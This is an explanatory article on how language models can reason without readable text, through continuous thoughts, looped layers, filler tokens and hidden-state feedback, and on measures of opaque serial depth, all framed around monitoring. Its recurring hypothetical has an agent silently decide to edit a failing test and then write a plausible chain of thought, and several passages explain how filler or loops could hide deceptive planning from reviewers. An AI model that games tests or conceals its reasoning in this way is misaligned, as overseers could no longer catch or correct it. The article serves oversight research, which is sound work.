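next input = *p*₁*e*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*e*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*e*(*x*ₙ)

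The mixture might be 60% "repair", 30% "edit" and 10% other words. It combines vectors the model already uses, so the method needs no extra training. A developer who records the probabilities can show readers the most probable words at each step. But twenty steps with three plausible words each allow about 3.5 billion sequences, so the list may not form a readable argument, and the exact weights could matter as much as the words.

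*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) keeps the reasoning in tokens but uses invented tokens instead of words. In its method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a model writes a short sequence of these tokens from a reserved vocabulary before it responds. The tokens mean nothing at first, so the IBM team alternates between two kinds of training. One starts from a written chain of thought and uses masking to force the useful information through the invented tokens. The other teaches the model to produce those tokens from the question alone. The team reports performance comparable to written reasoning with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

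Someone reading such a model's reasoning can see every symbol but doesn't know what the symbols mean. They could still count the symbols and compare them across runs. A symbol that appeared mainly before known cases of cheating would be a useful warning even if nobody could translate it. Some developers try to make the symbols translatable. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which each latent token stands for one segment of a written reasoning trace. During training, the developers hide the segment and make the model reconstruct it from the token.

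Chang and colleagues train a separate decoder to turn their invented tokens back into sentences. In their examples, the decoded calculations lead to the right answers, but the decoder output "Ethan" for "Eliza" and "miles" for "meters". The researchers call these errors inconsequential, which is fair for arithmetic, but in a case of suspected deception a wrong name could misidentify the victim. They also trained the decoder on ordinary written solutions, so a fluent translation may partly reflect what solutions usually look like.

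Latent diffusion models hide the drafting of a text. A diffusion language model starts from noise and refines a whole passage over several rounds. If it refines tokens, a reader can at least inspect the unfinished drafts. A latent diffusion model refines vectors and turns them into words afterwards, so the reader sees only the finished text. ByteDance Seed, a research team at the owner of TikTok, lists a paper on such a model. DailyPapers (2026) says in a short social media post, *ByteDance Seed just released Cola DLM on Hugging Face*, that the model has 2 billion parameters and separates overall meaning from token generation. DailyPapers also claims wins on eight benchmarks but gives no scores.

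### Text with a second channel beside it

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer keeps writing ordinary text and feeds the hidden state back as well. Its next input combines the two:

next input = (*W*ᴴ *h*ₜ) ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ *e*(*x*ₜ₊₁))

Here *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The new token controls how much each part of the previous hidden state contributes. The design gives results a second route back to the first layer, one that does not pass through a word. Written tokens already carry results back there, so the design does not fundamentally lengthen the chain of calculation.

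A reader can still see the whole chain of thought, but it may leave out more of the reasoning than before. The base model, which had not yet been trained on example conversations, often reached its answers with shorter written reasoning. Wang and colleagues expected this because the model can carry intermediate results in the hidden state without writing them down. The effect was weaker after they trained the model on solutions written in the ordinary way. They suspect that copying these solutions taught it to write everything out again. If so, the choice of training examples would partly determine how much of the reasoning remains visible.

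This design could mislead a reviewer more easily than Coconut, because a chain with a few steps missing looks normal, while Coconut leaves an obvious gap where the reasoning should be. Someone with the model's weights can learn more than the text shows, because the text and the weights together determine the hidden states. Wang and colleagues approximately recovered the stored values from the tokens alone by running the whole text through the model three times. The recovered values gave the same most likely next token as the originals at 99.88% of positions, although the test covered only four solutions averaging 420 tokens. An investigator could therefore recreate much of the unwritten computation after an incident, but would still have to work out what it meant.

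*The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) showed that a model can reason through a second channel besides its text. The researchers gave an existing model of 4.2 billion parameters a separate stream of numbers that passes from each token to the next, which increased the model's size by 3.6%. They then trained it on reasoning traces in which filler tokens replaced between 25% and 90% of the text. The model got 21% of GSM8K problems right when it had to answer at once, and 40% after 1,024 filler tokens and no visible reasoning. An ordinary model trained on the same data gained nothing from the fillers, and neither did the new model when the researchers set the carried numbers to zero.

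The ordinary version of this model scores above 90% on GSM8K when it can write out its reasoning, so the hidden channel is still a poor substitute. The filler experiment also comes from a single training run. With ordinary training, the model made no use of filler tokens. It learned to reason through them only when the training data left gaps in the text. A developer who adds such a channel for efficiency could therefore keep the reasoning mostly visible at first, then lose it when the training data changes.

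### Why training is difficult

The most basic obstacle is teaching a model to form useful vectors without written solutions to guide it. Hao and colleagues had hoped that Coconut could learn this from gradients alone, but without the staged training it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the model that learned only from questions and answers. Chang and colleagues explain that written reasoning gives a model a correct token to aim for at each step, whereas nobody knows what the correct vector would be.

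The method has also performed poorly on newer models. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 83.1% with written reasoning and 27.4% when it answered directly. It scored lower than either when it reasoned in vectors, with 16.9% using Coconut and 7.3% using CODI. These last two figures come from papers on competing methods, whose developers had less reason to tune Coconut and CODI well. Even so, the gap with written reasoning is so large that poor tuning probably doesn't explain all of it.

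The values in the hidden states may also be the wrong scale for use as inputs. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), which adds feedback to a small Qwen2.5 model, reports a typical magnitude of about 8 in the final hidden state, more than 500 times the 0.015 in the input embeddings. Training broke down within two steps until the researchers rescaled the fed-back state and lowered the learning rate.

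Training speed is another problem. Developers normally train a transformer on every position of a text at once, because they know all the correct tokens in advance. But the model has to compute these hidden states in order, because each one depends on the last. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the whole text through the model several times. Each pass uses the previous pass's hidden states, shifted by one position. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when it ran for longer. Using three passes in just 3% of the training batches kept the error steady through 30 rounds of feedback.

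A model trained this way may still work differently in use. Cai and colleagues compared eight training recipes and found that the one with the lowest error on held-out text produced a model no better than an ordinary one at generating answers token by token. A developer who chose a recipe by held-out error, the usual measure, would have picked one whose second channel gave no benefit when generating answers.

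Reinforcement learning is also harder, because the trainer must calculate how likely the model was to write each token, and that now depends on hidden states that the text does not record. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) notes that after each update to a model of this kind, the trainer must replay the history to rebuild the state. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues had only untested ideas for applying reinforcement learning to the full-bandwidth transformer. By November, Cai and colleagues had a working method for their own model, which stores the carried numbers along with each token and feeds them back during training. When they left this out, accuracy rose for 100 steps and then fell from 76% to 13% within the next 50.

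### How far the methods had scaled by late 2026

Published work had moved from GPT-2 to models with several billion parameters, which are still small by commercial standards. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training on example conversations, their best version scored 73.1% on GSM8K. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 68.4%, and one trained on 1 trillion tokens scored 70.1%. The best version needed about 1.5 times the training computation of the ordinary model trained on the same amount of text, and it processed each question twice.

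Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, used models with up to 4 billion parameters. They let each part of a layer read the outputs of deeper layers at the previous token, which raised average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%. The top layer was not the best source of feedback, probably because it specialises in predicting the next token, which the model receives anyway. Similarly, in the model by Cai and colleagues, the middle layers came to supply most of the carried state. This may make the state harder to read, since the middle layers are further from where the model produces words.

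Designs that remove the text still do much worse than written reasoning on harder problems. Chang and colleagues' invented tokens raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 33.5% to 54.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but the same model reached 69.4% with a written chain. Designs that keep the text and add feedback have done better. On two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Cai and colleagues' version scored 7 and 13 points higher than an ordinary model trained on the same data, and its solutions were about 9% shorter.

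Whether a developer would choose such a design for a large model depends partly on how much computation it needs. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compares models with feedback to ordinary transformers, at sizes from 60 million to 778 million parameters. At a fixed size and with plenty of fresh text, feedback saved up to 48% of the training computation needed to reach a given error. If the developer can also choose the size, a somewhat larger ordinary transformer does slightly better for the same training computation. But the larger model needs more computation for every token it generates, whereas feedback adds almost none, so a company with many users could still prefer feedback. The paper's fitted formula predicts that the savings will persist at 100 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the largest model trained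 in the study.

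## How do looped layers and filler tokens let a model reason between words?

Looped transformers and filler tokens let a model do more computation that doesn't appear in its text while still producing ordinary prose. A looped transformer repeats some of its layers before producing the next word, while filler tokens give the model extra computation as it outputs meaningless marks. Either method can be used with a normal chain of thought, so a reviewer may read a lot of written reasoning and still miss the most important step.

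### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer with four layers might run layer 1 once, then layers 2 and 3 three times as a pair, then layer 4 once. Each token passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so it gets eight layers of processing from a model with the weights of only four.

Suppose the prompt states that Ana reports to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Dev, and asks who is three levels above Ana. Layer 2 finds the entry for a name, and layer 3 replaces the name with that person's manager. (Real layers rarely have such separate functions.) The first run of these two layers turns Ana into Ben, the second turns Ben into Chloe, and the third turns Chloe into Dev, which layer 4 converts into a word. Without loops, the same four layers would only reach Ben. To go further, the model would have to write "Ben", which a reviewer could read, and start again at layer 1.

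Ordinary models run into this limit. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two facts in a row. The models found the first fact in their early layers and the second in later ones. When Biran and colleagues copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, up to 66% of the wrong answers became right. A loop builds this kind of copying into the model.

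Repeating a layer adds steps but no new facts, because a model stores facts in its weights and every run uses the same weights. If neither the weights nor the prompt contain the name of Dev's manager, a fourth run will not supply it. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in controlled experiments that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.4 billion parameters holds about 350 megabytes of facts, however often it loops. The looped models were much better than the ordinary ones at combining the facts they had.

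### A model trained to loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, the prelude *P*, then a core *R* of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers, the coda *C*. For an input text *x* and *r* loops, it computes:

*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*₀ = random numbers

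*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *r*

*p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

The prelude turns the text into vectors *e*. The core starts from a random state and updates it *r* times, receiving *e* on every loop. The coda then turns the last state into probabilities *p* for the next token. Geiping and colleagues compare the repeated use of *e* to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps and needs the data at each one. The random start encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting state.

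During training, the number of loops varied at random, which prepared the model to work with whatever number a user later chose. The average was 32, but the number was usually a little lower and occasionally much higher. At 32 loops, the eight layers provide 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of processing. To save memory, the researchers calculated corrections to the core from only the last eight loops.

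The first two full-size training runs failed. In one, the hidden states became nearly identical for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well after one loop and after 32. The third run used different normalisation and a lower learning rate, and continued for about 800 billion tokens.

The finished model depended heavily on its loops. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 34.9% with one loop, 57.2% with four, 66.1% with eight and 69.9% with 32. On GSM8K, it solved none of the problems with one loop and 42% with 32. The model wrote out its reasoning in both GSM8K runs, so the loops supported the written steps rather than replacing them.

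Geiping and colleagues also trained a second model with the same number of parameters that passed through the core only once. After each model had trained on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10.2% of the GSM8K problems and the other solved 2.2%. However, the looped model did about sixteen times as much layer processing per token. The comparison shows that loops can improve performance without adding parameters, but not whether a developer with a fixed budget should use it on loops.

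### What a loop is worth

Zhu and colleagues trained their Ouro models on up to 7.7 trillion tokens, more than any other looped model described here. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their whole stack of layers up to four times. They match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

Ouro can also stop early. After each loop, a small learned gate gives a probability of stopping, and the model stops once the accumulated probability passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.3 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the accumulated probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so with a threshold of 0.6 the model stops after the second loop. Simple training pushed the gate towards always using the maximum number of loops, because the later loops received more of the training and so kept improving. Zhu and colleagues had to add a training term that rewarded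 a spread of stopping points.

Each further loop tends to help less than the one before. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a four-layer model looped up to twelve times followed a simple rule:

accuracy = *α* log(*D*) + *β*

Here *D* is the number of layers of processing, and *α* and *β* are fitted constants. Under this rule, going from 8 layers to 16 adds as much accuracy as going from 16 to 32, with half the extra computation. On basic reasoning tasks, adding depth through loops raised accuracy 1.19 times as steeply as adding new layers.

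Matching a bigger model does not necessarily save computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept the amount of processing fixed at 20 layers and replaced more and more of the distinct layers with repeats of the same few. From 116 training runs, they fitted a formula for the size of ordinary model that a looped model is equivalent to:

effective parameters = *N*(used once) + *r*^0.46 × *N*(repeated)

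An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a layer helps as much as adding a new one, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all. With an exponent of 0.46, four loops make the repeated parameters count as about 1.9 times as many, and eight loops as about 2.6 times as many. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion.

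That is a poor trade-off if the goal is to predict text, which is what the formula measures. Looped models do relatively better on reasoning tests, according to earlier comparisons that Schwethelm and colleagues cite, so a developer who wants reasoning might still choose one. The exponent also depends on the design. Training only the last few loops, as Geiping and colleagues did, lowered it to 0.38, while passing several parallel streams of numbers between loops raised it to 0.65.

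Looped models are also prone to unstable training. Each loop multiplies the carried state by a learned matrix, and if that matrix stretches the state by 10%, 32 loops stretch it to about 21 times its original size. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced failed training runs to this kind of growth and built a model whose matrix can only shrink the state. Their version with 1.3 billion parameters scored 3 points higher on one group of benchmarks than an ordinary model with equal parameters and data. It reached up to 87.5% of the quality of an ordinary model twice its size. When Prairie and colleagues added loops to a trained model, the error fell and then levelled off, so a user cannot keep improving answers by adding more loops.

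Loops also take more time and memory to run. Each added loop is another full pass through the repeated layers, so each token takes longer to generate (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). The memory for stored intermediate results normally grows too, though Geiping and colleagues let later loops overwrite earlier results without lowering the model's score on a conversation benchmark. These drawbacks don't rule out a large looped model, and GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one.

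### Pausing before the answer

Filler tokens need no change to the layers. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) used a special pause token as filler. They added 10 or 50 copies after a question and ignored the model's predictions until it had processed the last copy. Each pause adds one more column of hidden states, which can attend to the question and pass information on to the answer.

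The models had to learn to use these columns. During the main training run, Goyal and colleagues placed pauses at random points in ordinary text, amounting to about 10% of each sequence, and did not train the model to predict them. They then trained the model on each task with pauses after the question. With both kinds of training, a model with 1 billion parameters did better on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When they added pauses only during the task training, the gains were fewer and smaller, and the GSM8K score fell.

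Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task called 3SUM to show what filler tokens can do. The model gets a list of digit groups and must determine whether any three add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

A model can split this work among dots. One dot adds 10 and 73 to get 83, and in the next layer the same dot searches the list for 27, the entry that completes the sum. Other dots handle the other pairs at the same time, since no dot depends on another's result. A list of twelve entries contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs.

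Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on the task. On lists of twelve entries, the model scored 100% with filler dots and 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long. Lists of six entries were easy with or without dots. In a second task, the model had to undo a shift in the digits and then count the pairs that added up to zero, but the shift was given only at the end of the input. Filler that mostly repeated the input raised the best score from 78.7% to 93.6%, compared with 95.1% when the model wrote out a solution.

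The 3SUM model learned to use the dots only from a specific mix of training data. Half the examples contained dots, and half contained written sums of every pair, which showed the model a method it could carry out in parallel using the dots. A model trained on dots alone did no better than one that answered immediately. Pfau and colleagues also tried written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, and the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine training runs. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that the ability might emerge if ordinary text turned out to contain enough parallel reasoning to learn from.

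### Leading models without special training

The first tests on commercial models came in 2023, when Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 produce unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before answering. He reported in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* that the models did not benefit.

Later models did benefit from filler. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, tested models on questions that need two or three facts in a row, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. The filler greatly improved the results of the most capable models, and repeating the question several times helped about as much. Brauer and colleagues recount that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions rose from 18% to 34%. Neither they nor Greenblatt attribute the gain to training on filler, though nobody outside Google can check how the model was trained.

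Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models whose internals they could also examine. The table shows accuracy without filler and with a helpful amount of it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Give the last letter of a name that the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
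| Solve a chain of small equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

DeepSeek V3's gain on the first task is small, and choosing a good filler length after seeing the results may have inflated some of the figures. The results on equations are more convincing because every length of filler produced a significant gain. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question had no effect. Despite its 480 billion parameters, Qwen 3 improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

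Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason in writing, could produce its own filler. Brauer and colleagues gave it examples and told it not to reason in words, and it wrote the filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. The model wrote filler on request, so the experiment does not show that models choose to hide their reasoning this way.

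To test whether the model used the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored hidden states at the dots from one addition problem into a second, which added the same number to a different fact. This raised the first problem's answer from about 96th place to 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The dots therefore carried information that affected the result, though they usually did not determine it alone.

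### Width and depth

Filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel, while loops let it take more steps in sequence. In the example with Ana's managers, a four-layer model with a row of dots could use one dot to look up Ana's manager, another to look up Ben's and a third to look up Chloe's. But the first dot doesn't produce "Ben" until layer 3, and layer 2 at the next dot can read only the output of layer 1, so the second lookup can't use the result of the first. The model finds all three links at once and has only layer 4 left to join them. With loops, it can follow the links one after another.

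The equation task is consistent with this, even though each of its steps depends on the last. A problem might state that *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21, then ask for 3*y* − 79, so the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. Brauer and colleagues found that these values appeared in DeepSeek V3's hidden states in the same order across layers with filler as without it. Filler gave the model more room to compute the same short chain, but the whole chain still had to fit into one pass through the layers. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

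Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved the general limits for a slightly idealised transformer. With filler alone, the model can solve exactly the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, and more filler within that size limit does not take it beyond them. If the number of loops also grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can solve problems that are probably beyond any such circuit, including whether two points in a network are connected. To check this, it can find all pairs of points joined by one link, then by up to two, four, eight and so on. Ten doublings cover a network of 1,000 points. Filler provides the space to consider all the pairs at once, and loops provide the ten rounds. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that similar results hold for several types of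 attention and model widths.

For a reviewer looking for deceptive intent, looped layers are a greater worry than filler tokens because they add depth. An agent might use filler to compare many possible excuses at once, but each comparison would have to be short. Sustained deception needs a series of steps that build on each other, and loops let the agent take more of them before it writes its first word.

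The two methods also look different in a transcript. A row of 300 numbers before an answer is easy to notice, and a developer can delete it and see whether the answer changes. But Pfau and colleagues point out that filler can be any text that takes little computation to produce, and Greenblatt's repeated questions worked about as well as counting. The agent in the rounding example could restate the developer's request in full before it edits the test, which would look careful, while the model used those positions to work out something else.

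Loops leave no trace in the text. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, a 2026 paper on a looped design, lists this as an advantage because loops, unlike pause tokens, don't use up context length. The agent could try to repair the rounding function, see that the attempt fails and settle on changing the test, all before it writes "Let me look at the expected value." The chain of thought that follows might be fluent and seem complete, even though the agent had already decided what to do before writing it.

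A developer could record how many loops each token took. When Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop looping once its prediction had settled, it needed 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. On an unsafe question, its hidden states settled most slowly at the key part of the wording. Such a record shows where the model used the most loops, but not what it computed in them. Huginn solved no GSM8K problems with a single loop, so a developer can't simply turn off looping to make the model reason in text.

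Ouro provides a little more evidence of its reasoning because it can predict the next token after every loop. Zhu and colleagues report that these predictions agree with the final output better than written reasoning does, which they take as a sign of greater faithfulness. For the rounding agent, the predictions might show a switch from "repair" to "edit" at the third loop, but not whether the agent had misunderstood the rounding rule or had decided to fool the developer.

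## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

A developer who loops a model's layers or feeds its hidden states back in needs to estimate how much unwritten reasoning the change allows. The developer can calculate from the design how many steps the model can carry out between one readable token and the next. This can be done before training, but it gives only an upper limit. Alternatively, the developer can stop a trained model from writing out its reasoning and see which problems it still solves.

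### Counting steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, rather than by counting layers, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. They ask, for example, whether a normalisation step, which rescales a vector, is a layer of its own, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a simpler one. A circuit is a set of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, so gates that work side by side don't add to it.

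The worked example is a small network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit does one multiplication and one ReLU, which gives a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs at the same time, adds the results in pairs over two rounds, and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
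- The output does one round of multiplication and two rounds of addition, which gives 3.

The total is 9. Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* rounds, which is why logarithms appear in all the formulas below.

Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a circuit that computes the function and use its depth as an upper bound.

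A model's whole response can be treated as one large circuit, with a copy of the model for each token and some points marked as interpretable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one interpretable point to the next. If every token counts as interpretable, a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens has no more opaque serial depth than the forward pass that produces its last token.

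The researchers calculated bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Layers | Bound | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds at most 20 steps.

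Changing the architecture can make a much bigger difference. In the next table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the size of the hidden state and *K* the number of continuous thoughts. The formulas show how depth grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
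| Transformer with continuous thoughts | *L* × *K* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with unreadable memory that lasts between queries | no limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

In a recurrent network, a path of computation can go up through the layers or sideways from one token to the next. With 50 layers and 100,000 tokens, it can have about 100,050 steps, compared with 50 in a transformer with the same number of layers. Each continuous thought returns the path to the first layer and adds another full pass through the model. If the model can also save hidden states and work on them again in a later session, the path can keep growing for as long as the model is in use.

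Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound in seconds, but its bounds are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. The bound was 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only part of the network, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They suggest mixtures of experts probably reduce depth, but much of the difference comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in their example and 48 in Gemma.

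### Which points count as readable

All these figures depend on which points someone marks as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a point, and considering what training has optimised that point to do. Learning to predict human text gives tokens their ordinary meanings, while reinforcement learning also rewards tokens that help solve problems. The researchers think text prediction still has the stronger influence in current reasoning models, but that its influence could weaken as developers scale up reinforcement learning. They concede that deciding which points are interpretable will involve significant judgement.

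Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule that developers can apply before training. Redwood Research published an earlier version on its blog on 10 September 2026. Their measure, NLS depth, is the length of the longest path that passes through no "natural-language-rooted" point. To qualify, a point must meet these conditions:

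- The model first learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The point outputs only tokens that got their meanings from that early training, apart from a few markers with a defined purpose.
- Nobody has since modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.
- Training does not send gradients back through the point from later steps.

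Coconut's continuous thoughts don't qualify because they are vectors from outside the vocabulary and gradients pass through them. Abstract Chain-of-Thought's invented tokens don't qualify either, because they enlarge the vocabulary. A written chain that reinforcement learning has gradually turned into gibberish still qualifies, because the model learned those tokens from human text and nobody redesigned the model to use them as something else.

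Sheffield and colleagues accept this odd result on purpose, so a low NLS depth does not guarantee that anyone can read the model's reasoning. A developer can't know before training how garbled the chain will become. A rule requiring legible text might also encourage developers to train the chain to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. The researchers suspect that garbled reasoning will be easier to fix in a model with low depth.

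The condition about kinds of data closes a loophole. A developer could train a model to turn its hidden states into long passages of text after each step and then turn the text back. A reader would see English at every step, but the words might only be a code for the hidden states.

The two groups disagree about Soft Thinking, which feeds a weighted mixture of ordinary tokens back into the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixtures as interpretable because they consist of familiar tokens and need no new training. They also cite a finding that only a few of the possible reasoning paths matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues count the mixtures as opaque because the model's early training didn't include such inputs. Over 1,000 steps, the two groups' estimates of how much the model can work out without writing it down differ by a factor of 1,000.

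Both groups assign a low depth to diffusion models that refine a passage of text over several rounds, as long as only tokens pass between rounds. However, if one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a stricter rule that would let a model output only a few tokens at a time.

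### From 8,600 steps to 8.6 million

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* the size of the hidden state and *S* the length of the text in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from large sums, either across the numbers in a vector or across the tokens that attention covers.

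Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Since log₂ 8,192 = 13 and log₂ 131,072 = 17, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, for a total depth of 8,600. Increasing the text to about a million tokens raises the depth only to 8,900. Running the full stack twice per token doubles the original 8,600 to 17,200. If the model takes 1,000 latent steps instead of writing 1,000 tokens, the depth is 8.6 million.

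These figures aren't comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because the two groups allow different gates. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can often replace several. They also pack pairs of 16-bit numbers together and run some operations in parallel. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the other group's 4,490 for the same model. (The approximate formula gives 1,976.) Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret architecture report its depth as a multiple of a known model's, calculating both the same way.

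Ordinary transformers get deeper only slowly. Among open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. No open model that reasons in text exceeded an NLS depth of 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep splitting it between model size and data in the same way, depth will grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

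Looping a whole model twice therefore adds as much depth as several years of ordinary growth. But a developer can also loop 60 layers twice instead of using 120 separate layers, which leaves the depth about the same. It is hard to judge a looped model's depth without knowing the number of layers and repeats.

A small change to a looped model can matter more than the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues proposed saving memory by letting different loops share stored results. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this would make depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens, because the first loop at a new token can read what the last loop computed at an earlier one. An unwritten calculation can therefore continue across the whole text. They count such a model as closer to recurrent networks than to ordinary transformers.

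### False alarms and blind spots

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a much higher NLS depth than similar models, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could not contain a plan. When the researchers left these steps out, the longest remaining path was 25% shorter. The drop is smaller than 12,200 steps might suggest, presumably because other long paths run in parallel.

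They suggest that a developer explain such exceptions by disclosing how much computation and how many learned parameters the steps involve. Larger gates could handle this procedure, but the problem would return with a bigger table. They would prefer a measure that gives less weight to long paths that do very little computation.

Kimi-K3 carries a state from token to token, but an equivalent calculation can perform much of this computation in parallel, so the model's depth is only moderately greater than an ordinary transformer's. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, but less so than if the model had reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

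NLS depth can also miss a dangerous change. Suppose 1,000 agents, each already able to reason for a long time in vectors, switch from sending each other text to exchanging hidden states. Because they work in parallel, the longest path may barely change, while the amount of connected computation that nobody can read grows about a thousandfold. Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the largest amount of computation in any group of models whose exchanges don't pass through readable tokens. They worry that once a company has deeply recurrent models, connecting them this way may be easy.

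### What models manage without a chain of thought

The 8,600 steps of depth are single operations on numbers, not whole thoughts, and each layer of the invented model uses 86 of them. Researchers find out how much useful reasoning fits into that depth by measuring no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it must answer without writing any reasoning.

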